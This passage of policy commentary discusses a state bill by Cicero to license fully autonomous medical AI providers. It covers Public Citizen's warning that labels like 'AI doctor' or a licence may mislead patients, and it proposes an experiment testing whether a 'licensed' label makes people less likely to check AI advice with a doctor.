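Public Citizen warns that terms such as "AI doctor" can make patients think a system has a physician's judgement and obligations. A licence could strengthen that impression. Under Cicero's bill, patients of a fully autonomous system must acknowledge that they are receiving care from an "Autonomous AI Provider" licensed by the state. They would also be told if the licence was provisional, but probably not if the company had obtained it because the state missed a deadline.

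Cicero replies that people will use medical AI anyway, and that a licensed service with insurance is safer than an unregulated chatbot. That may be true even if patients misunderstand the licence. Researchers could show volunteers the same mistaken medical advice from a system labelled "licensed", "provisionally licensed" or "unlicensed", and count how many say they would check it with a doctor. If the "licensed" label makes people much less likely to check, the state should list the system's tested tasks and error rates beside the label, or choose a different word.
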